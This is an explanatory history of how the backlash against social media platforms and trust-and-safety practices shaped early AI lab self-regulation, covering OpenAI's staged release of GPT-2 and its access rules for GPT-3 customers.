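# How the backlash against social media platforms shaped early AI lab self-regulation

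## The backlash against social media and the methods platforms adopted in response

The techlash is the public and political backlash against large technology companies, especially social media platforms, that began in about 2016. Politicians, journalists and researchers blamed the platforms for foreign interference in elections, the misuse of personal data and violence that spread through their feeds. The companies responded by hiring moderators, lengthening their rules and publishing reports on what they removed. During the same years, a few labs building large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and later Anthropic, had to decide who could use their systems and for what. Few laws covered these decisions, so the labs regulated themselves. Many of their measures resembled those of social media platforms, including rules for users, automated filters, bans and reports on abuse. It is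 harder to establish how much the techlash shaped those choices, because the labs had other examples to copy and other fears.

### The events behind the techlash

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with close ties to the Kremlin, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. A campaign like this, which tries to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, is called an influence operation. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia's Use of Social Media* (2019) that the agency had tried to hurt Hillary Clinton's chances and help Donald Trump, mostly by inflaming existing quarrels over race, immigration and guns. The agency spent little on advertising, about $100,000 on more than 3,500 ads, according to Lawfare's *What the Mueller Report Tells Us About Russian Influence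 Operations*. Facebook's estimate that the accounts might have reached 126 million people was the figure most people remembered.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) notes that this number counts everyone who could have seen the content over two years. The study linked survey answers from 1,496 US Twitter users to the posts in their timelines. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and strong Republicans, few of whom needed persuading, had about nine times as many of these posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average timeline held roughly 4 Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes.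 Its data cover only Twitter and cannot rule out an effect on Facebook. Still, the evidence that Russia tried to influence voters is far better than the evidence that it changed anyone's vote.

This hardly mattered politically. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's vice chairman, had already concluded that "we cannot expect social media companies to take adequate precautions on their own."

UN investigators compiled hundreds of accounts of crimes against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, including gang rape, the killing of children and the burning of villages. They described Facebook as a useful instrument for spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet, and they called the company's response "slow and ineffective" (Euronews, 2018). In November 2018, Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility,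 and agreed that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite offline violence (Facebook, 2018).

The Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in March 2018, was about privacy. A researcher's personality quiz on Facebook had collected data from the roughly 270,000 people who installed it and from their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's later estimate. The data went to a political consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook's rules forbade the transfer, but the company had built the interface that let outside apps collect friends' data, and it had largely trusted developers' promises about how they would use it. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion. Of all the episodes, this one most resembles the situation of a company that sells access to an AI model over the internet, because the harm came through an outside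 developer with legitimate access.

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The company reported that it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of them at upload. So about 300,000 copies appeared on the site before Facebook removed them.

### How the platforms' methods work

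The methods platforms used in response to the backlash came from an older profession, trust and safety, whose members write rules for users, detect abuse and act on it. The Trust and Safety Professional Association's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* traces the profession back to spam, phishing and fraud on early web services, though almost no company had a dedicated team before the early 2000s. After 2016, companies applied the same tools to propaganda and hate speech, with far more staff.

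American law gave platforms wide discretion over what their users posted. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects an online service from liability for most of what other people post on it, with exceptions such as federal criminal law and copyright. It also protects the service when it removes users' posts in good faith.

Content moderation means deciding which posts to allow and removing or blocking the rest. It starts from written community standards. A policy team defines each forbidden category, adds examples and exceptions, and turns these into instructions that thousands of reviewers can apply in roughly the same way. Facebook did not publish its detailed instructions until April 2018.

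Because no company can have people read billions of posts, platforms first screen them with a classifier, an automated system that sorts text or images into categories. Typically, the classifier scores how likely each post is to break a given rule. The platform automatically removes posts that score above a high threshold, sends those in a middle band to human reviewers, and leaves the rest alone unless a user complains. Lower thresholds catch more harmful posts but also more harmless ones. In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta, Facebook's parent company, estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, at a time when it was removing millions of items a day. It then raised its thresholds, required several layers of review in some cases, and halved its US mistakes within a quarter.

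Bans apply to accounts rather than individual posts. Platforms record violations as strikes, which lead to restrictions, and ban users who accumulate enough strikes or commit one grave offence. Many offenders do not know the rules. When Meta let users erase a first minor strike by completing a short course, nearly half of those who answered its questions had not known the rule they broke, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Determined offenders get around bans by opening new accounts.

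Platforms try to remove an organised deception network all at once. Investigators look for technical traces and patterns of behaviour that tie accounts together, and judge the network more by its false identities than by the opinions it posts. The company then publishes a threat report describing the abusive networks it found and removed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an Iranian operation in which "creator" personas, including fake political scientists, wrote content and "amplifiers" spread it. Meta reported that it caught the network before the operation had built an authentic audience. Outsiders can seldom check such claims, and companies can't report the networks they missed.

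Companies also share what they find about terrorist content. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of digital fingerprints, or hashes, which became part of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the body they founded the next year. Software converts an image or video into a short string of characters, and near-identical files produce near-identical strings. When one company adds the hash of a terrorist video to the database, the others compare new uploads against it without needing a copy of the video, and each decides what to do with a match. The method only catches material that someone has already identified, and editing can defeat it. After the Christchurch attack, the companies added hashes for more than 800 visually distinct versions of the same video.

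Transparency reports at first covered only government requests for user data, which Google began counting publicly in 2010. The large platforms later added figures on the content and accounts they remove. Meta's most useful measure is prevalence, an estimate of the share of all content views that go to violating material. Meta has also reported wrongly removing less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. This can be true even if one or two in ten removals are mistakes, because the first figure is a share of everything posted and the second is a share of only what Meta took down. An error rate just under 0.1% could still mean hundreds of millions of wrong removals in three months. Changes in measurement can also affect the figures. The prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise in late 2025 because Meta had changed how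 it trained its reviewers.

The Oversight Board, which Facebook (now Meta) established and funded in 2020, was the most ambitious of these methods. Its members, who do not work for the company, review selected appeals from users and questions from Meta. Meta must follow their rulings on individual posts. It can reject their policy recommendations but responds to each one publicly. By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 recommendations and had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of them. That share is hard to interpret because it combines recommendations Meta agreed to implement with those it agreed only to explore. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Board told Meta to make its election enforcement more transparent and consistent after failures involving political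 accounts in the United States and Brazil.

### The platforms cut back

The journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), writes that investment in moderation peaked between Trump's first election and the start of Joe Biden's presidency. Layoffs followed at Meta, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. Newton blames sustained pressure from American conservatives and the example of Elon Musk, who dismantled much of the moderation at X, formerly Twitter. He also blames the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which has clear benefits but, in his view, helped turn an idealistic profession into compliance work.

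Meta loosened its rules and enforcement in January 2025. It kept searching proactively for illegal and high-severity material but relied more on user reports for lesser violations. Meta has described the effect on prevalence as limited, and its figures support this for most categories, but not for violent and graphic content on Facebook. The prevalence of that content was 0.06–0.07% in late 2024, rose to about 0.09% in early 2025 and 0.19–0.20% by the third quarter, then fell to 0.15–0.16% at the end of the year. If Meta measured it the same way throughout, prevalence more than doubled in twelve months. Meta attributed part of the rise to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

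In the later cuts, platforms replaced people with AI. WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) described a plan to automate staff reviews of new features for risks to privacy, minors and public debate. In March, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its content enforcement and that it would rely less on outside vendors. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Large language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, according to Financial Times reporting in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), and Meta expected them to handle 90% of tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), in an account of platforms replacing moderators with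 AI, noted that TikTok was also planning to cut 300 jobs in July.

Meta and some of its employees disagree about whether AI moderates content worse than people do. In November 2026, employees told The Guardian that some moderation groups were "skeleton teams" that had lost up to two-thirds of their people, and that AI tools miss nuance, especially outside English, as summarised in bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). One of them, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), had tried to contact colleagues about a problem and discovered that their teams no longer existed. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, though such a count also grows when more people hear of the group.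 Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Meta and the employees could both be right, because the average over all languages can improve while results in a small language get worse. Facebook's failure in Myanmar happened in a language that few of its reviewers could read.

### Other traditions and the evidence for influence

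AI labs could have learned caution from sources other than social media. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw commonly tells the software's maker in private, allows a fixed time for a repair, often 90 days, and only then publishes. The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* presented this field as an example for AI to follow. Biologists have argued for decades over dual-use research, work that can serve both medicine and weapons. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked two teams that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets to leave key details out of their papers. The board reversed itself the following March, and the journals published both papers that year. A community of philosophers and programmers also worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known version of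 their argument, and several founders of OpenAI took it seriously when they set up the lab in 2015. They mainly feared that a model would escape human control, a risk that no platform's community standards address.

Because AI labs' practices have many possible sources, their resemblance to the platforms' practices proves little about their origin. Evidence that the techlash shaped a particular decision comes in three grades. The strongest is testimony from someone who took part in the decision that the platforms' experience was a reason for it. Such testimony is more credible in a document from the time than in a later speech to legislators, who tend to welcome regret about social media.

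The movement of staff or tools from platforms to AI labs is weaker evidence that the backlash influenced the labs. Trust-and-safety workers who took jobs at AI companies brought know-how with them, but this doesn't establish why the labs hired them. A lab may hire a former Facebook investigator simply to catch fraud. Much of that know-how also predates the backlash, so a lab can use it without having learned anything from the backlash itself.

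The weakest grade is resemblance, where a lab's practice merely looks like a platform's. A lab that bans abusive accounts may be copying Facebook, but it could also have taken the practice from email providers, which were blocking spammers long before 2016.

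## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of English text for a page or more, often convincingly. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. AI researchers at the time normally published their trained models along with their papers, so that others could check and extend the work. OpenAI published its paper but released only the smallest of the four versions it had trained. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the larger versions to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts and spam. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), this was the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons.

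In May OpenAI called this approach "staged release," which means publishing increasingly capable versions of a model so that people can study the effects of each one before the next is released.

### How OpenAI reached the decision

In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane reconstructed the decision as part of a doctoral project that included 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021. He gives the OpenAI staff pseudonyms, and most of the story comes from a senior employee he calls Cameron.

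The idea of holding back a model was older than GPT-2. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) had warned that attackers could get new AI software much more easily than hardware, because researchers publish so openly and often reproduce new algorithms within days or weeks. It asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a finding, and left the question open. Its 26 authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, and Miles Brundage, then at Oxford, who soon joined the company. All three also signed the GPT-2 announcement.

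Soon after that report, OpenAI adopted its Charter, a short statement of principles. The company wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". No other prominent lab was making this argument in public. But it was still only an argument, and one of the 2018 report's authors, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that it was easy to talk about publication norms.

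OpenAI staff played with early versions of GPT-2 during 2018, and Cameron recalled asking people whether they should worry about having made "deep fakes for text". Many reacted with alarm, and most, Cameron included, were confused about what to think. Some told him "don't release this before the midterms", the US congressional elections of that November. The model improved as training continued. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good it had become. He posted samples for his colleagues, noting which had come out on the first try, and the worry spread.

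They also hurried because of competition. In January 2019 Google researchers published a post about a related design, Transformer-XL, and listed generating realistic, long articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and others didn't expect Google to do anything unusual about release, and they wanted to frame the discussion before someone else did. Withholding GPT-2 also made sense only as long as nobody else had published a model as good.

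### What the backlash contributed

The most direct evidence that the platforms' experience mattered is a remark by Amodei, who then helped lead OpenAI's research and later became chief executive of Anthropic. Within a week of the announcement, he told two AI researchers from Facebook that the people who designed Twitter and Facebook "didn't consider that they might be changing the nature of discourse" in a democracy, and that the world was now suffering the consequences. This is testimony of the strongest grade, or close to it, because Amodei had signed the announcement and was speaking at the time, to fellow researchers rather than legislators. However, he was using the platforms as a cautionary example to defend a decision OpenAI had already made, and he did not say that OpenAI would have released the model without that example. The word "techlash", which the article applies to AI researchers'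 motives, is Axios's own.

Another OpenAI interviewee mentioned misinformation on Facebook during the 2016 and 2018 elections as part of the political context. This is weaker evidence, since it is a recollection and Shevlane gives it half a sentence, but it fits with the warning about the midterms, which is hard to explain without the 2016 election. In the announcement, OpenAI also pointed to political actors already using fake accounts and teams of trolls against people online.

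Almost all of this evidence concerns the harm done by influence operations, not the blame directed at the platforms. Someone could fear automated propaganda without knowing about any Senate hearing on Facebook. When Clark later tried to persuade a student not to release a copy of GPT-2, he cited Russia's disinformation during its 2014 annexation of Crimea, which came before the techlash. Only Amodei's remark is about the builders' failure to think ahead about what they were building. Nothing in the interviews suggests that OpenAI's staff worried about facing fines or hearings themselves.

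There is better evidence for the other motive, concern about far more powerful AI. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI wanted to withhold GPT-2 both because of possible misuse and as "a symbolic thing". He expected progress to keep speeding up, and thought that unless labs started changing their publication habits while the change still looked like a joke, they would not be ready five years later, when it would matter a great deal. A colleague on the policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, also spoke of "some symbolism". OpenAI made much the same point more carefully in its announcement. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, quoted its Charter, and named biotechnology and computer security as the fields that had already debated such questions. It did not cite social media companies as a model or a warning.

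It seems likely that recent elections gave OpenAI's staff a vivid idea of what might go wrong, and that their expectations about later systems made them willing to stage the release of a model whose own dangers they doubted. Nobody has said whether the example of the elections would have been enough on its own.

### Four stages

The philosopher David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to most new technologies: people learn what a technology does to society only after it has spread, when its effects are hard to undo. Shevlane reads staged release as an attempt to escape this dilemma. A lab publishes a weak version and watches what people do with it, while lending the stronger versions to selected researchers. It uses what it learns from both to decide on the next step.

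| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the newly public model | Share of full size | What OpenAI said about the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | It followed research with partners on misuse and benefits |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | The gain in credibility over the last size was small, and strong evidence of misuse was lacking |

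Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with more of them usually writes better. (OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Four research groups had agreements to study the larger versions of GPT-2. In one of them, at Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain studied whether the model could help a propagandist. Their Foreign Affairs article, reprinted in Majalla as *Not Your Father’s Bots*, describes a hypothetical campaign in which people write the false opening of a story and the model writes the rest. For their first experiment, they used only the version that anyone could download. They gave it the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report on a seized North Korean ship, had it write 20 continuations, and kept the three most convincing. In an online survey, 500 people each read the two opening paragraphs followed by either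 one of the three continuations or the rest of the real article.

Of those who read the best invented article, 72% found it credible, compared with 83% for the real article and 58% for the worst of the three invented ones. About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and the proportion varied little among the groups.

These numbers somewhat overstate the model's ability. Every reader started with two paragraphs of real Times reporting, and the researchers had discarded 17 of the 20 continuations. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 125 people, which gives each percentage a margin of error of roughly seven to nine points. Still, 58% is high for a story made up by a machine, and a real campaign would also discard its bad drafts.

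*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported three experiments in which people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's text from a person's, but reading it did little to change their views on policy. Eady and colleagues later found much the same for the real Russian accounts on Twitter. Kreps and McCain considered the result less reassuring than it might seem. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, they argued that the Russian agency had wanted to entrench opinions rather than change them, and that a flood of machine-written noise might make citizens stop listening.

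The August results made OpenAI more cautious about releasing language models. By November, the Cornell group had compared three sizes of GPT-2 on a credibility scale of 0 to 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small gain between the two larger models as a reason it was more inclined to release the full model.

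OpenAI had less success with detection. In August it wrote that a working detector would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, while its own research reached the low to mid 90s. Detectors need to be this accurate because people write so much ordinary text. Suppose a website receives a million posts from people and a thousand from a machine, and a detector is right about 95% of each. It catches 950 of the machine's posts and wrongly flags 50,000 human ones. At 99.9% it would still flag about as many human posts as machine ones. OpenAI's final detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company judged too low for use without other evidence, such as data about the account that posted it.

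By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code or actual cases. A group at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible. It trained versions of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing until they produced propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. A successful operation would have been hard to detect, so the lack of known cases over those nine months is only modest evidence that the model was harmless.

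### Why the delay was so short

Shevlane estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2. He calls this a partial success. Training a copy cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 in rented computing, the text was free on the internet, and OpenAI had published much of the code. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated the model.

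In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a similar model trained on news articles. The team had started work only in April. A user could give Grover a headline and a web address and get a matching article, which made it better suited to fake news than GPT-2. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team kept the largest version from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, checked applicants by looking up their names on Google. In September the team released that version to everyone, arguing that similar models were now available.

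When OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter model on 20 August, it noted that nobody had yet released a full-size model. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released one. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing, most of which Gokaslan considered wasted because they trained ten models and the first turned out to be the best. He thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000.

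In September, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and let the user choose a style, such as that of Reddit's forum for conspiracy theories. Critics of OpenAI had often said that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be of much use to a propagandist, so CTRL removed one of their better arguments. Salesforce wrote that it had consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations, and that the consultation brought in values from across society. But a member of the Partnership's staff told Shevlane that the staff had supplied a list of questions, which Salesforce answered in private, and that the Partnership never recommended release.

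All these projects relied on Google's cloud computing, which the Brown students got for free. Google makes its own AI chips, called TPUs, and for a while large models of this kind were much easier to train on them than on chips from its rival Nvidia. According to Gokaslan, papers that used TPUs were good marketing. Google's team was happy to help the Brown students but asked them to release their model quietly, because it did not want headlines about handing out dangerous computing power. Nvidia responded with Megatron, a model of 8.3 billion parameters. It published the training code, which would help sell chips, but withheld the model, a decision Cameron attributes to fear of bad publicity.

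Other companies also went along with OpenAI. Hugging Face, a start-up committed to open-source AI, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect. A company can tell its researchers not to publish, and its lawyers and press officers may want it to. Universities have much less power to do this, and an undergraduate working during his holidays has no employer who could stop him.

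### Connor Leahy's change of mind

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate studying in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would release it unless somebody changed his mind. The work had taken him around 200 hours and about $43,000 worth of computing, which Google gave him. His copy was much weaker than the original, but this only became known later. He assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and its secrecy had made the project more attractive to him: "It was much cooler to do something scary".

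The next day Leahy had a call with Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team. Clark described possible misuse in more detail than the announcement had, and Leahy took the risk more seriously afterwards, but he still leaned towards release. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris agreed that releasing this model would not do much direct harm, since a tool for generating babble was a small danger compared with future AI systems. But he argued that those systems would be safer if labs were used to taking their time, and that OpenAI was trying to start that habit. Leahy changed his mind at once. He didn't want to become famous as the first person to break the norm, and he did not release the model.

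Leahy was persuaded by the precedent argument, which would hold even if GPT-2 were harmless. It depends only on some later model being dangerous and on people remembering how labs behaved before. The misinformation argument depends on facts about GPT-2 itself, such as how well it writes, who else has a copy and whether propagandists are short of writers, and every replication made it weaker. OpenAI took its examples for the misinformation argument from social media, while the precedent argument came from people who were thinking about superintelligence. Leahy is a single case, and he already admired Shlegeris's institute. But the precedent argument also came from inside OpenAI, in Cameron's talk of preparing for five years ahead.

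Leahy seems not to have considered that if a lab raises the alarm over a model that turns out to be harmless, researchers may learn to ignore the next alarm.

### The critics and the replies

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was advertising. GPT-2 was a larger version of existing models, and on some tests it was only slightly better than earlier ones. One test measured perplexity, roughly how badly a model predicts the next word, on Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 scored 17.48, compared with the previous record of 18.3, and a researcher joked on Twitter that this difference of 0.8 must be what made it dangerous. OpenAI added to the suspicion by letting journalists try the model before other scientists, and by raising money and moving away from being a non-profit. Shevlane points out that the suspicion was almost unavoidable, because a lab that claims to have built something newly dangerous is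 also claiming to have built something new. The interviews suggest that the staff's worry was sincere, though they could also have wanted attention. The precedent argument requires attention, since others can't follow a precedent they haven't heard of.

Others objected to the policy itself. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that it was a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without making anyone safer in the long term. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and Nvidia, thought the dangers were still far away. Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University, by contrast, called the decision "amazingly responsible". Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI company Fast.ai, saw no real alternative, though he thought OpenAI had explained its decision badly.

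Zellers had the most practical complaint. He thought the biggest danger was in not releasing the model, because researchers need a generator to build a detector, and an adversary who secretly trained a better generator would face no defence. His team used Grover to demonstrate the approach, adapting it to recognise the kind of fake news it generated, and he considered this a good enough answer for the time being.

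One researcher whom Shevlane interviewed doubted that access leads to defences so reliably, noting that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced a great defence against nuclear weapons. Robin replied that AI researchers could help with detection but had no idea how someone might use a language model to bring down a government in East Africa, while experts on disinformation did. Shevlane adds that a detector has no effect until platforms pay to run it on everything their users write. OpenAI's detection figures are also evidence against Zellers's position, at least for text from GPT-2.

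On access, however, the critics were right, and OpenAI's restrictions hurt its own aims. When Zellers and his colleagues asked to study GPT-2, OpenAI offered them a demonstration page running a smaller version, with no way to change how it chose its words, so they built their own model. The Brown students also built a copy after failing to get access. In both cases, shutting out researchers helped produce the copies that undercut the delay. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly so that outside researchers need not fear losing it when they publish something unflattering. OpenAI had already found a different solution for GPT-3 in 2020, when it let people use the model over the internet but kept it on its own servers. Robin described this as finishing business left over from GPT-2.

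### The argument over GPT-2 in 2025

OpenAI used staged release again for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended it. The paper also describes how staged release can fail. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the model leaked 12 days later.

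In March 2025, OpenAI itself took a less favorable view of its decision to withhold GPT-2, in a document titled "How we think about safety and alignment". The company wrote that it had once imagined AGI arriving in a sudden leap, in which case the only way to prepare would be to treat current systems with more caution than they seemed to need, and it cited the withholding of GPT-2 as an example. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and believed that the way to make the next one safe was to release the current one and learn from it.

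Brundage, who had left OpenAI the previous autumn, objected on X. He wrote that the GPT-2 release had been entirely consistent with OpenAI's current philosophy, because the company released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of it had rested on a belief in a sudden leap. He granted that an immediate release would probably have turned out fine, but said this didn't show it would have been responsible given what people knew in early 2019. He was most troubled by the burden of proof he saw in the new document, under which a lab keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

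Brundage is mostly right about the procedure. OpenAI published larger versions three times after February and explained its decision each time. But in the February announcement, OpenAI gave no schedule and promised only to discuss the matter further in six months, not to release the full model. The term "staged release" did not appear until May. Anyone who read only the first announcement would have thought OpenAI was refusing to release the full model.

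Both sides can find support for their view of OpenAI's motives in what Cameron told Shevlane. He explained the decision much as OpenAI did, as a rehearsal for more dangerous systems. His reason, though, was that progress was fast and would get faster, which is reason enough to practise early even if progress is steady and involves no single leap. On another occasion he spoke to Shevlane of "discontinuous jumps in capability", but he was describing multiple jumps, such as a lab sees when it trains a much larger model.

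The burden of proof is the part of the dispute that still matters, but the GPT-2 case cannot settle it. The delay of a few months slowed researchers somewhat, and the harm it might have prevented never appeared, but the model was too weak to do much. In 2026 labs again held back some of their strongest models, which were more capable than GPT-2.

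## OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 customers, 2020 to 2022

Once someone had downloaded GPT-2, OpenAI could not see how they used it or take it back. With its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI kept the ability to monitor use and withdraw access. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering it through an application programming interface (API), which let customers use the model without receiving a copy. A customer's software sent text over the internet to OpenAI's servers and received the model's continuation. The API was OpenAI's first commercial product, and it came with rules about what customers could build.

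### How OpenAI controlled access

An API gives a lab control only while people can't get a similar model elsewhere. GPT-3 took far more computing power to train than GPT-2, a barrier that Shevlane calls a "compute moat". Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee who had worried about GPT-2, expected it to last "a year, at best". Connor Leahy, who had decided not to release his copy of GPT-2, later helped lead EleutherAI, a loose collective that wanted to give researchers an open GPT-3 to study. Google could not lend the group enough chips, and a global shortage then delayed those another company had ordered. By February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, EleutherAI's largest model had 20 billion parameters, roughly a ninth as many as GPT-3.

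Developers who wanted to launch a product built on GPT-3 first had to pass a review. According to OpenAI (2020), reviewers asked who would use the product, how risky it was and how the developer would deal with misuse. They also asked how open-ended the product was, because one that passed any request straight to GPT-3 would let its users get around all the other rules. On the application form, OpenAI asked for the maximum length of inputs and outputs and a short video of the product at work, including its response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. Applicants usually heard back within two business days.

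Each customer had a text quota and had to apply to raise it. The quotas limited how much spam anyone could produce and made it harder to steal the model by training a copy on its answers.

OpenAI also ran classifiers on the model's input and output. In March 2021 GPT-3 was writing about 4.5 billion words a day, which would have taken 37,500 people to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours each. OpenAI used one classifier to look for political text, in case somebody used GPT-3 to write propaganda for a US presidential election. It gave developers safety tools, such as a filter for toxic output. Cameron told Shevlane that the company assumed its developers were "well-intentioned but lazy" and would use a safe tool if it saved them work.

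After a developer launched a product, OpenAI staff sometimes asked for test accounts and tried to misuse the product. They could also check automatically that every request still began with the agreed instructions. If a developer broke the rules, OpenAI could cut off access.

These checks addressed the weakness that the Cambridge Analytica scandal had exposed at Facebook, which had largely trusted outside developers' promises. But OpenAI did not mention Facebook when it announced the review, and Apple had been vetting apps for its store since 2008, so the resemblance does not establish that the scandal influenced OpenAI's checks.

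### What customers could not build

At launch, OpenAI said it would end access for harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grass-roots support). Its guidelines soon became much more detailed. According to Shevlane, they ruled out products that posted to social media or news sites, targeted advertisements, did political work, involved adult content, or dealt with people in sensitive settings such as psychiatry or credit checks. A February 2021 entry in the changelog of OpenAI's *Usage policies* specifically excludes generators of tweets and Instagram posts. In *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer quoted a rule under which OpenAI sometimes approved tools for summarising text if they took in no more than a paragraph.

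In November 2021, OpenAI published a separate list of content that customers could not knowingly generate: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, political persuasion, spam, deception and malware (OpenAI, 2021). Most of the list resembled social media platforms' community standards. OpenAI said it was banning adult content because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

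The existence of such a policy is weak evidence of the techlash's influence. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that websites and providers of public computers had long had similar rules. The restrictions on medical diagnosis, credit checks and sorting people by race or sex also came from worries about faulty or biased decisions. The bans on political content, automated posting and astroturfing are much more closely connected to the events of 2016.

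OpenAI explicitly tied one rule to earlier influence operations. It had capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because people in those operations had written long misleading texts by hand, according to *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which Miles Brundage and other OpenAI staff published less than two years after the launch. This explanation is better evidence of a connection than any resemblance, because it links a particular product setting to what propagandists had done. Like most of the evidence about GPT-2, though, it concerns the propaganda and not the public anger at the platforms.

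### Judging each use

A lab that publishes a model makes one decision for all its users, including poets, tutors and propagandists. Staged release hardly changes this, since a smaller model is worse at nearly everything, harmful or not. Shevlane argues that an API lets the lab judge each use separately, so it can approve a tutor and refuse a bot that writes tweets. He calls the general approach "structured access", in which people use a model through a channel the lab controls, without receiving the model itself.

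He explains that developers treat a model as a tool when they offer it through an API, and as information when they publish it. People can often share the harmless part of sensitive information and withhold the rest, but an AI model can't be divided this way. Microsoft found this with DialoGPT, a chatbot it feared would give offensive replies. It published the model without the code needed to read its replies, so users could get no use from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

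OpenAI could also watch how people used its strongest model and withdraw permission later, which eases the dilemma that Collingridge described. But by then a customer may have built a business on the permitted use, and both the customer and OpenAI would lose money if it were banned.

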